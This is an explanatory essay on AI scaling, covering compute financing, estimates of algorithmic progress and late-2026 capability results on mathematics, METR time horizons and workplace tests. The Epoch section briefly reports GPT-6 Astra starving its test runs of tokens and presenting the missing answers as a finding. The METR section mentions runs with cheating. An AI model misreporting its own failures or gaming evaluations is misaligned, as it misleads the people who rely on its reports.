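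The accounts of Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public, give the best view of what scaling costs. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports from the company's filing that revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The company made an operating loss of $567 million after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. It mainly blamed computing bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. Most of the $23.3 billion net loss was an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares.

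Anthropic's operating loss includes $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations. Without them, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

Anthropic has agreed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that this total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected computing payments. The $895 billion equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The payments are due over many years, so Anthropic can meet them if it keeps growing quickly, but it probably couldn't if revenue stayed at its current level.

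Much of the money for new data centres comes from the large cloud companies, which build them and rent them out. Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that investment spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their businesses by the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, raise money from shareholders or use up savings. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank of England expects large technology companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. That is over twice as much as the year before and about 8% of all bond borrowing by financially sound companies.

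The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes this financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy its chips. If one such company ran into trouble, its suppliers and lenders could lose money, and investors might then refuse to fund the others. The Bank credits AI investment with supporting economic growth and does not predict a crash. But scaling now depends on lenders' confidence, which it did not when companies could pay for everything out of their profits.

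### When spending stops growing

The amount of compute a developer can buy is its spending multiplied by the compute each dollar buys. Genewein and colleagues put the growth of investment at about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade and the growth of compute per dollar at about 1.5-fold:

2.5 × 1.5 = 3.75

This is close to the fourfold growth of the largest training runs, and most of it comes from spending. Chips have gotten cheaper in this way for six decades and may well continue to, but spending can't keep multiplying. Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure has risen about fourfold a year and reached nearly $40 billion a year in late 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. At that rate it would pass $10 trillion in four years and, in a little over five, $60 trillion, Epoch AI's figure for what all the world's workers earn in a year.

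Once spending levels off, compute grows only because chips get cheaper, at a rate of 1.5-fold a year. A fourfold increase then takes 3.4 years instead of one. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov similarly expects that funding will be unable to sustain the present pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Without that success, repeating this decade's growth in pretraining compute would take until about 2050.

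Supporters of scaling can answer that the ceiling rises as AI earns more. If machines could do even a tenth of the world's paid work, they could earn trillions of dollars a year, and investors would have good reason to spend on that scale. Anthropic's figures give this some support. Its revenue rose twelvefold in a year, three times as fast as its spending on compute. Its quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47% in the third quarter, which the company attributed partly to lower prices, but even 47% a quarter would multiply revenue about 4.7 times in a year. But revenue can't keep growing that fast beyond the early 2030s, because it would soon exceed the output of the whole economy.

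Fourfold growth could therefore continue for a few more years, with some slowing from about 2028 as text runs short and training runs reach their maximum practical length. A larger slowdown is likely around 2030, when a single machine would cost developers hundreds of billions of dollars. None of these shortages would stop growth, and a financial crisis would most likely delay it by only a few years, because the data centres already built would remain usable. If human-level AI needs a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP, developers would have to earn a great deal of money from earlier AI systems first, or wait until the 2040s for cheaper chips.

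## How much of past progress came from scale

If compute grows more slowly after about 2030, progress will have to rely more on better methods. The claim that "merely scaling" will fail also depends on how much methods have contributed so far. This is hard to measure because developers have nearly always changed compute and methods together. GPT-4 was trained with about 4,000 times as much compute as GPT-2, but also with better data and better training methods.

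### Effective compute

Researchers compare the two by asking how much compute a better method saves. A method that gets the same result with half the compute has doubled what they call algorithmic efficiency. Multiplying this by the physical compute gives the effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose that in one year compute grows fourfold and efficiency threefold. Effective compute then grows twelvefold, so a developer who kept last year's methods would need 12 times last year's compute to match the new model. Because the two factors multiply, their logarithms add up, which gives a simple way to divide the credit:

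compute: log 4 / log 12 ≈ 56%

methods: log 3 / log 12 ≈ 44%

Researchers can't count algorithmic efficiency directly, as they can count chips, so they either infer it from the results of published models or compare models trained with and without a particular improvement. Most include better training data under "methods", because it also lets a developer reach the same result with less compute.

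### Estimates from published models

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected the results of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard sets of text, along with each model's date, size and amount of training data. They then took the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues and assumed that each parameter and each token became more useful every year:

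effective parameters = N × e^(at)

effective tokens = D × e^(bt)

Here t is the number of years since a starting date, and a and b are the rates of improvement. The best-fitting rates implied that the compute needed for a given result halved about every 8.4 months, with a plausible range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. They estimated that between 2014 and 2023, methods became about 22,000 times as efficient and training compute grew about a millionfold. On a log scale, compute accounts for about 58% of the combined growth.

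Ho and colleagues also divided the credit using Shapley values, a technique from game theory that averages how much each factor adds across every possible order of adding them. By this measure, scaling accounted for 95% of the improvement from an early Transformer (2018) to GPT-2, but only 59% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2016 one.

The researchers never observed a 22,000-fold saving directly. They extended a trend over nine years in which compute grew as methods improved, so their statistical analysis can easily attribute gains from one to the other. They also assumed that every developer had equally good methods at any given date. Anson Ho later called this assumption "clearly false" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), and accepted that correcting it might show that methods improved much more slowly.

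In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared the compute and MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, allowing for differences between developers. For a model scoring 50%, ten times the compute would raise the score to about 69%. At the top of the range, they attributed 80% to 90% of performance to compute. Methods shared across the field had become 7.5 times as efficient, while the best model's compute had grown about 5,000-fold.

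The 5,000-fold increase in compute looks too high. The first of the two top models, Llama 2, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which takes about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. The other, GPT-4.5, probably took about ten times GPT-4's compute, or 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is a 250-fold increase over Llama 2. Compared with the 7.5-fold gain in shared methods, compute would still account for most of the progress, though its share on a log scale would be 73% instead of 81%.

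Methods mattered far more for small models. The compute that major developers needed to reach a modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold in about two years. Mertens and colleagues also found that one company could release two models whose efficiency differed more than 40-fold. Compute is a much better predictor of who will have the best model than of how good any particular model will be.

### Improvements that grow with scale

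These estimates mostly assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every size. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a counterexample, the mixture-of-experts network, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. In Davidson's illustration, which uses invented numbers, this design is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary network in a training run of 10²⁰ FLOP, but four times as efficient at 10²⁵.

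If developers adopted the design at 10²⁰ FLOP and then scaled up to 10²⁵, its measured efficiency would rise from 1.1 to 4 even though only the compute had changed. A study of the period would record that rise as steady algorithmic progress.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for this effect by training small models themselves. They changed one component of a Transformer at a time:

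- the activation function, a simple non-linear step inside each layer
- the way the network records the order of the tokens
- normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range
- the schedule for shrinking the parameter adjustments during training
- the optimiser

Most of these changes reduced the compute needed by less than half, and their gains overlapped. For a small model, multiplying all the separate gains since the LSTM, the recurrent network that was standard before the Transformer, gives a 21.7-fold improvement, but the actual improvement was 7.9-fold.

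Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size, up to 29 million parameters. The changes made to the Transformer since 2017 saved about the same proportion of compute at every size. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM kept growing: to reach a fairly high loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute, and to reach a lower one it needed 29 times as much. They extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023, and added estimates from other studies:

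| Improvement | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and training text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other improvements counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 times | 100% |

The first two depend on scale and account for 88% of the measured progress, so those gains would have been much smaller without more compute. For a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the improvements together would reduce the compute needed by a factor of only about 20.

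The total is very uncertain because it depends on how much more slowly the LSTM's loss fell with compute than the Transformer's. Changing the difference between their slopes by 25% can put the total anywhere from 485 to nearly 36,000. The large share attributed to scale-dependent improvements is less sensitive to these changes than the total. But Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data, and their analysis ends in 2023, so it excludes reasoning models.

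This result means that how much progress is credited to compute rather than methods depends partly on definition. The Transformer was a single invention, made in 2017, but its advantage over LSTMs kept growing because developers kept scaling. A series of ever larger Transformers with mixture-of-experts layers becomes 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at twofold, which counts as no progress.

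### Old methods with new compute

Gundlach and colleagues published the curves they fitted, which give a rough idea of what an old method might do with a modern budget. C is the training compute in FLOP:

LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 / C^0.067

modern Transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 / C^0.093

With GPT-4's compute of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the LSTM would have a loss of about 2.7. A modern Transformer would reach the same loss with about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, not much more than GPT-2 used. So a developer using 2016 methods and as much compute as GPT-4 would get a model that predicted text about as well as GPT-2 rebuilt with modern methods.

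Scaling would still have helped the LSTM enormously, since its loss at 10¹⁷ FLOP is 4.8. Branwen thought recurrent networks would probably have worked with enough compute. These results are consistent with that, but they suggest the LSTM would have needed nearly 3,000 times as much. This estimate extends the LSTM's curve by about eight orders of magnitude, so it could be badly wrong. It may also understate the LSTM's disadvantage, because the experiment used passages of only 128 tokens and Transformers tend to have a bigger advantage on long ones.

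Real models give a little more evidence. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) tests how many items in a prompt a model can keep matched to the right properties. In Pythia, a series with an older training recipe, the number hardly changed across five models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters (3, 4, 6, 4 and 4). In the newer Qwen2.5 series, it rose from 3 at half a billion parameters to 24 at 3 billion, then fell to 16 at 7 billion.

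This comparison isn't quite fair evidence that scaling an old recipe could never produce the ability. Every Pythia model was trained on about 300 billion tokens, whereas Qwen's developers used up to 18 trillion, so the Pythia results show only the effect of adding parameters. Another old model, OPT-6.7B, reached the test's maximum of 24.

A cleaner test comes from another field and uses SAT solvers, programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. In 2020 Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider ran 2019 solvers on hardware from around 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on 2019 hardware. According to Ho and colleagues, both combinations solved about the same number of problems, so twenty years of better methods had helped about as much as twenty years of better machines.

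### New methods with old compute

Researchers have tried the reverse test more often because it is much cheaper. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, rebuilt a network that LeCun had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits. He kept the network the same size but used modern training techniques, and it made 60% fewer errors.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU. Epoch AI calculates from this that efficiency grew two- to fivefold a year, or roughly 30 to 3,000 times over five years. Developers often train a small model on a larger one's output, a technique called distillation. This comparison, as is usual, doesn't count the compute used to train any such larger model.

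The most systematic attempt to measure this is *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), by Dwarkesh Patel and Han. They took public training recipes and data sets from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained a model on every combination, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Changing the recipe from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, a recent open model, improved results as much as using 3.7 times the compute, while changing the data improved them as much as using 12 times the compute.

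Combining the newest recipe with the newest data had the same effect as giving the oldest pair about 15 times as much compute, well short of the 44 times you get by multiplying the separate gains. The improvements evidently overlap, as they did for Gundlach and colleagues. The largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about half of GPT-1's compute, so they would miss most of the benefit of anything that works best at scale. Patel and Han also point out that much research on models made large runs possible, for example by keeping training stable, and their method doesn't measure that contribution.

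Better data complicates the claim that more data won't be enough, because the 2025 collection is both larger and more selective than the 2019 one. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended. The 2025 collection draws on the whole web, but a program trained to recognise useful pages throws most of it away.

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge adds that developers now create training data for the abilities they want models to have. Qwen3 was trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, whereas Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages. He expects Llama 2 to be better at answering questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, which no benchmark measures. Some of the apparent gain in efficiency is therefore a change in what models learn, and it may not carry over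 to tasks that nobody created data for.

### Is reasoning training more scale or a new idea?

Training models to reason by reinforcement learning is the largest change of method since 2023. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates how much ordinary scaling it replaced. Ho and Arden Berg plotted the scores of OpenAI's earlier models against their training compute and used the curve to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, its likely successor with reasoning training. On a test of doctoral-level science questions, it would have needed about nine times as much. For Anthropic's models, the central estimate was around ten times, with individual estimates between 1 and 100.

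Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute, so the tenfold gain is hard to attribute to scaling. Ho and Berg think the change may have been a bigger improvement than the Transformer, at least on these tests. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* also reports that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on the later stages of training a smaller model.

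But there is also a good case for counting reasoning training as scaling. Its method, reinforcement learning, was decades old, and developers had already used it to make language models more helpful. Reasoning training also needed a large model to start from. Epoch AI notes that it would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model the size of GPT-2. Its benefit therefore depends on scale, as the Transformer's does.

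About half of the gain in Anthropic's models also came from letting them think for longer, so that they wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens. This takes more compute too, though developers use it after training. After o1 showed that the method worked, OpenAI scaled it up for o3. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) warns that progress may slow once developers have scaled reinforcement learning up to the limit of their available compute.

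Whether o1 counts as scaling depends on the definition. If scaling means keeping the method unchanged, o1 was something new. In that sense, a sceptic who predicted in 2023 that a bigger GPT-4 would still be poor at contest mathematics was largely right, as GPT-4.5 showed. But supporters of the broader scaling hypothesis can fairly reply that they always counted reinforcement learning among their general learning methods.

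*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* rejects the comparison with compute altogether, arguing that changes of this kind can't really be expressed as efficiency. Ho and Berg partly agree. They say that for very large gains, the equivalent amount of pretraining couldn't be done because there isn't enough text.

### Dividing the credit

Some other estimates of efficiency growth are much higher than those from 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into a single scale, and its main method implies that efficiency grows about sixfold a year. In 2026, Anson Ho's best guess, including reasoning training, was tenfold a year, with a range of 2 to 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls.

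The table works out compute's share for each rate, assuming that compute itself grows fivefold a year:

| Growth in efficiency per year | Where the rate comes from | Compute's share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | Small models with old and new recipes and data | 78% |
| 2.1 times | Experiments on LSTMs and Transformers, extended to 2023 | 68% |
| 3 times | Statistics on 231 language models | 59% |
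| 6 times | 38 benchmarks combined | 47% |
| 10 times | Ho's best guess, including reasoning training | 41% |
| 60 times | Cost of matching an existing model | 28% |

The bottom row is a poor guide to progress at the frontier. Catching up is easier than going first, partly because a developer can distil the model it wants to match. The top row errs in the opposite direction, because its experiments were too small to show most scale-dependent gains. In the remaining estimates, compute accounts for between about 40% and 70% of progress.

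AI's past progress came from both more compute and better methods, and each explains a large part of it. Better methods alone would not have produced today's models on the hardware of 2016.

### Whether ideas could replace more compute

AI systems now do some AI research. If better methods could fully replace extra compute, these systems might keep speeding up progress without any more chips. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculated that this would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the gain has been about 9% since coding agents arrived, though it seems to be rising.

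The technology writer Ramez Naam cites their model to support a more sceptical conclusion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he argues that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He says keeping the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Cunningham and colleagues' own figures imply a much smaller shortfall, since 15 is less than twice 9. But both accounts imply that new ideas can't yet replace growing compute.

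Scale-dependent improvements strengthen that conclusion, because gains attributed to researchers in past estimates came partly from larger training runs. Davidson accepts this but thinks the effect is small. In another example with invented numbers, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the newer model with the 2025 methods would take 10²⁶ FLOP, so the new methods appear to be 3.3 times as efficient. If the company tested the new methods at the 2025 size, they might be 2.5 times as efficient. Most of the gain would remain, because compute has little time to grow between measurements.

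Only the companies can check whether real gains look like that, by training their latest recipes at the previous year's size. Davidson wants them to publish the results.

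## What the strongest models of 2026 can and cannot do

Anyone can test what a finished model does, even though outsiders can't separate the effects of its size from those of its method. The results for 2026 are uneven. In November, a model helped prove the most famous conjecture in mathematics. In the same month, six recent models tried the everyday work of a research institute, and none did any of it to the standard the institute expects of its staff.

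### Open problems in mathematics

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof by Alpöge and Claude ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, and *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic soon used Claude to cut it to 76,000. The short version is less than 4% as long as the library of human-written mathematics that supported the work.

Alpöge is an expert, so the proof doesn't show how far Claude would have got without an expert. An earlier result gives a better idea. In August Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. According to Anthropic, Claude began by generating and trying 650 ideas. Over two sessions it wrote 31 million tokens, or about 23 million words, which would take a mathematician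 writing 2,000 words of notes a day more than 30 years. It improved on decades-old work related to the hypothesis.

James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told Scientific American that the problem had needed a real new idea and that Claude's result seemed to provide one. That counts against Marks's claim that bigger computers calculate more but never have new ideas. The magazine also said that the Riemann hypothesis itself was no closer to being solved than a week earlier, but the proof came three months later.

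It is harder to say who supplied the main idea for OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Scientific American reports that the model used an approach developed by two mathematicians, Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Another mathematician, Buckmaster, who had been working with Alpöge on closely related equations, alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied the rumours and said the company's model had solved the related problem independently, by totally different means. Smithsonian magazine reports that the computing power probably cost millions of dollars.

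Even if the approach came entirely from people, everyone who had tried to carry it through had failed. These results are strong evidence against a general limit on what calculation can achieve. But because computers can check formal proofs, the results are much weaker evidence about work that no program can check.

### Tests with little room left

Three difficult tests show how quickly scores have risen:

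| Test | Best score early on | Best score in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (January 2025) | 74.2% (November) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | under 1% (March 2026) | 99.9% (September) |

On a revised version of FrontierMath's hardest tier, GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Epoch AI, which runs the test, then declared the tier saturated.

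Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert questions from many academic subjects. It excluded questions that leading models could already answer, so the first scores were bound to be low. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 74.2% with tools. The rise is far too large for the filtering or the tools to explain away, but it mostly concerns knowledge and reasoning that specialists have already written down.

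ARC-AGI-3 matters more to the dispute because Chollet and his colleagues designed it to measure learning. To get full marks, a model must finish unfamiliar games in about as few moves as people who were also new to them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, which means it learned these games about as efficiently as people do. Critics who stress sample efficiency would not have expected this so soon.

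The ARC-AGI-3 score may partly reflect practice, however. Once a test is public, developers can build thousands of similar games for a model to practise on. The model would then resemble Sutskever's student who spends 10,000 hours on contest problems, whereas a person who does well on the test has usually had no such practice. The score shows fast learning within one kind of puzzle, and it would take a new kind of puzzle to show how far the skill extends.

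### Tasks as long as a working week

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. Its staff give models tasks mostly from software engineering, machine learning and computer security, and fit a curve to the results. The curve can be written as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs and k sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. It isn't the time the model spends working, which is usually several times shorter.

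METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5, from August 2025, a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour working week is more than 17 times GPT-5's horizon.

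That surprised even people who follow these measurements closely. In January, Ajeya Cotra forecast a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, and by March Cotra had conceded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already looked much too low.

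Half the time is a low standard for an employee. The table shows what the curve would imply for a model with a 40-hour horizon if k were 0.8:

| Required chance of success | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours |
| 80% | 7 hours |
| 90% | 2.6 hours |
| 99% | 8 minutes |

The last row is only an illustration. METR doesn't report horizons at 99%, because measuring them would take many more short tasks. But the row shows how a model could finish a week's work surprisingly often, and someone would still need to check almost everything it does.

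The horizons are also uncertain. METR's range for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model of June 2026, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives about 11 hours if runs with cheating count as failures, 71 if they are excluded, and more than 270 if they count as successes. Only five of the 228 tasks then in use took people 16 hours or longer, so METR added longer ones for its November update.

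The trend is more reliable than any single figure. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler redid the analysis assuming more uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, although a systematic error could make individual horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This makes only the early part of the trend less impressive than it looked.

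Models have much shorter time horizons on real work than on METR's tasks. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the people who do them have as little background knowledge as a new employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. Naam calculated these ratios by converting Epoch Capabilities Index scores into horizons, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. But OpenAI also reports that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones.

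Testing models that must answer immediately, with no written working, comes closer to showing what the network can do without long reasoning. *Think Fast*, an earlier study, measured the time horizons of such models, and its median forecast was that they could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts GPT-6 Astra's at probably 15 to 40 minutes already. Longer thinking therefore can't explain all of the recent progress, though the network may have improved through better training as well as greater size.

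### An employer's standard

Epoch AI tested whether models could do its own work by giving six of them 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Its researchers graded the results against the requirements a human employee would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model.

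In the October round, the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say in *We tried to automate Epoch* that they would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported 82% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Even so, no model met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models analysed a data centre about as well as a contractor would.

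The failures mostly involved judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. Even with many examples of Epoch AI's graphics, Fable 5.1 produced a chart too crowded to read easily. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which limits how much they can gain from trying again.

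The absence of any passes may partly reflect how the tasks were chosen. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If researchers drop each task once a model can do it, models will keep failing the tasks that remain. The rise in the top score from 65% to 82% in about a month is more informative, provided the two rounds are comparable.

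Other tests of work give similar results, but the top model varies. ORGWorld tests models in simulated nine-hour workdays in which their duties change and they have to follow an organisation's rules. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of these days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). Models have many chances to make a mistake over a whole day, so a modestly more reliable model can complete far more days.

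GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from fields such as law, finance and chip design, but *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) calls it bad at software engineering. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* had already found the model's predecessor weaker than Claude in that area. If scale alone determined a model's abilities, the leading companies' models would probably have more similar strengths. The differences suggest that what developers choose to train for matters a good deal, as Pinker's view of intelligence as a collection of mechanisms would predict.

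### Judging ideas

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, included tasks with no automatic check. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

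Models' judgement does seem to be improving. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models of a year earlier were clearly below it. But METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. People have to do the marking, and they often disagree.

*TASTE* (August 2026), a study by Baig, Joren and Benton, compared models' choices with experts' labels on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, while the researchers estimated that people would agree 77% of the time. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance.

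With only 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% on the test 95% of the time. The best model's 60% is therefore barely distinguishable from guessing, and the newer models may be no worse than the old ones. Luck is unlikely to explain the gap between that 60% and the 77% that people score. But since people reach only 77%, the test may partly measure the particular preferences of its experts.

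METR saw a related weakness in individual models. Claude Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that no earlier public model had, but on an open-ended research task it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on (METR, 2026). Its successor, Mythos 5.2, again improved substantially on checkable tasks, but METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

Sutskever described roughly this pattern, in which models are far better at what they have practised than at deciding what is worth doing. Supporters of scaling can answer that developers haven't yet found a good way to reward judgement, and that scores may rise quickly once they do, as they did in mathematics. To reward judgement, developers would need reliable examples of it, which are scarce when experts disagree or when a decision's outcome takes years to appear.

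### Driving

Driverless taxis now have a long record, though LeCun cited the lack of cars that can drive anywhere as a sign of how little AI can do in the physical world. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo, a sister company of Google, had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That distance is about 400 lifetimes of driving, assuming 13,500 miles a year for 50 years.

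On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says there were no collisions or injuries, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

Crash rates depend mostly on ordinary traffic, where a computer has the advantage of never getting tired or distracted. A closed freeway with police across it is rare, and a driver has to understand why the police are there. Most new drivers would know not to go around them, even if nobody had taught them that case. Waymo's system isn't a scaled-up language model, so its mistakes are weak evidence of how far language models can go. But its record shows that a machine can be much safer than people on average and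 still handle some situations worse than almost anyone.

### Is this human-level?

Hendrycks and colleagues give the most detailed published profile of a model's abilities in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). Their standard is a well-educated adult, and each of their ten abilities, which come from a psychological theory of human intelligence, is worth ten points:

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
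| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Nobody appears to have published the profile for a model of late 2026. The ARC and computer-use results suggest higher scores for reasoning and vision. But if a model's parameters still don't change after release, it presumably scores at or near zero for storing memories. Full marks on everything else would bring its total to 90.

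A total score also hides how uneven a model's abilities are. In a comment under the October article by Hong and colleagues, a reader noted that GPT-5's score falls from 57% to roughly 24% under a scoring method that penalises unevenness. The reader also compared the profile with GPT-5's result on the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects, where it did acceptable work 1.7% of the time. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so that figure is out of date, but it illustrates how little a respectable average can reveal about a model's ability to do paid work.

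In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that, by reasonable standards, human-level AI already exists. They said general intelligence doesn't require perfection or mastery of every subject, since no person has either. That is fair, because a brilliant chemist who speaks no Mandarin is still intelligent. But the chemist could learn Mandarin over a few years and retain it, whereas a model can only consult notes on a new subject until its developer retrains it.

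Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI at work, comes close to agreeing with Chen. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) counts an AI as AGI if it is as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. He calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by this standard, and says its weaknesses are no longer simple errors or invented facts, which makes them harder to describe. He also notes that the definition leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

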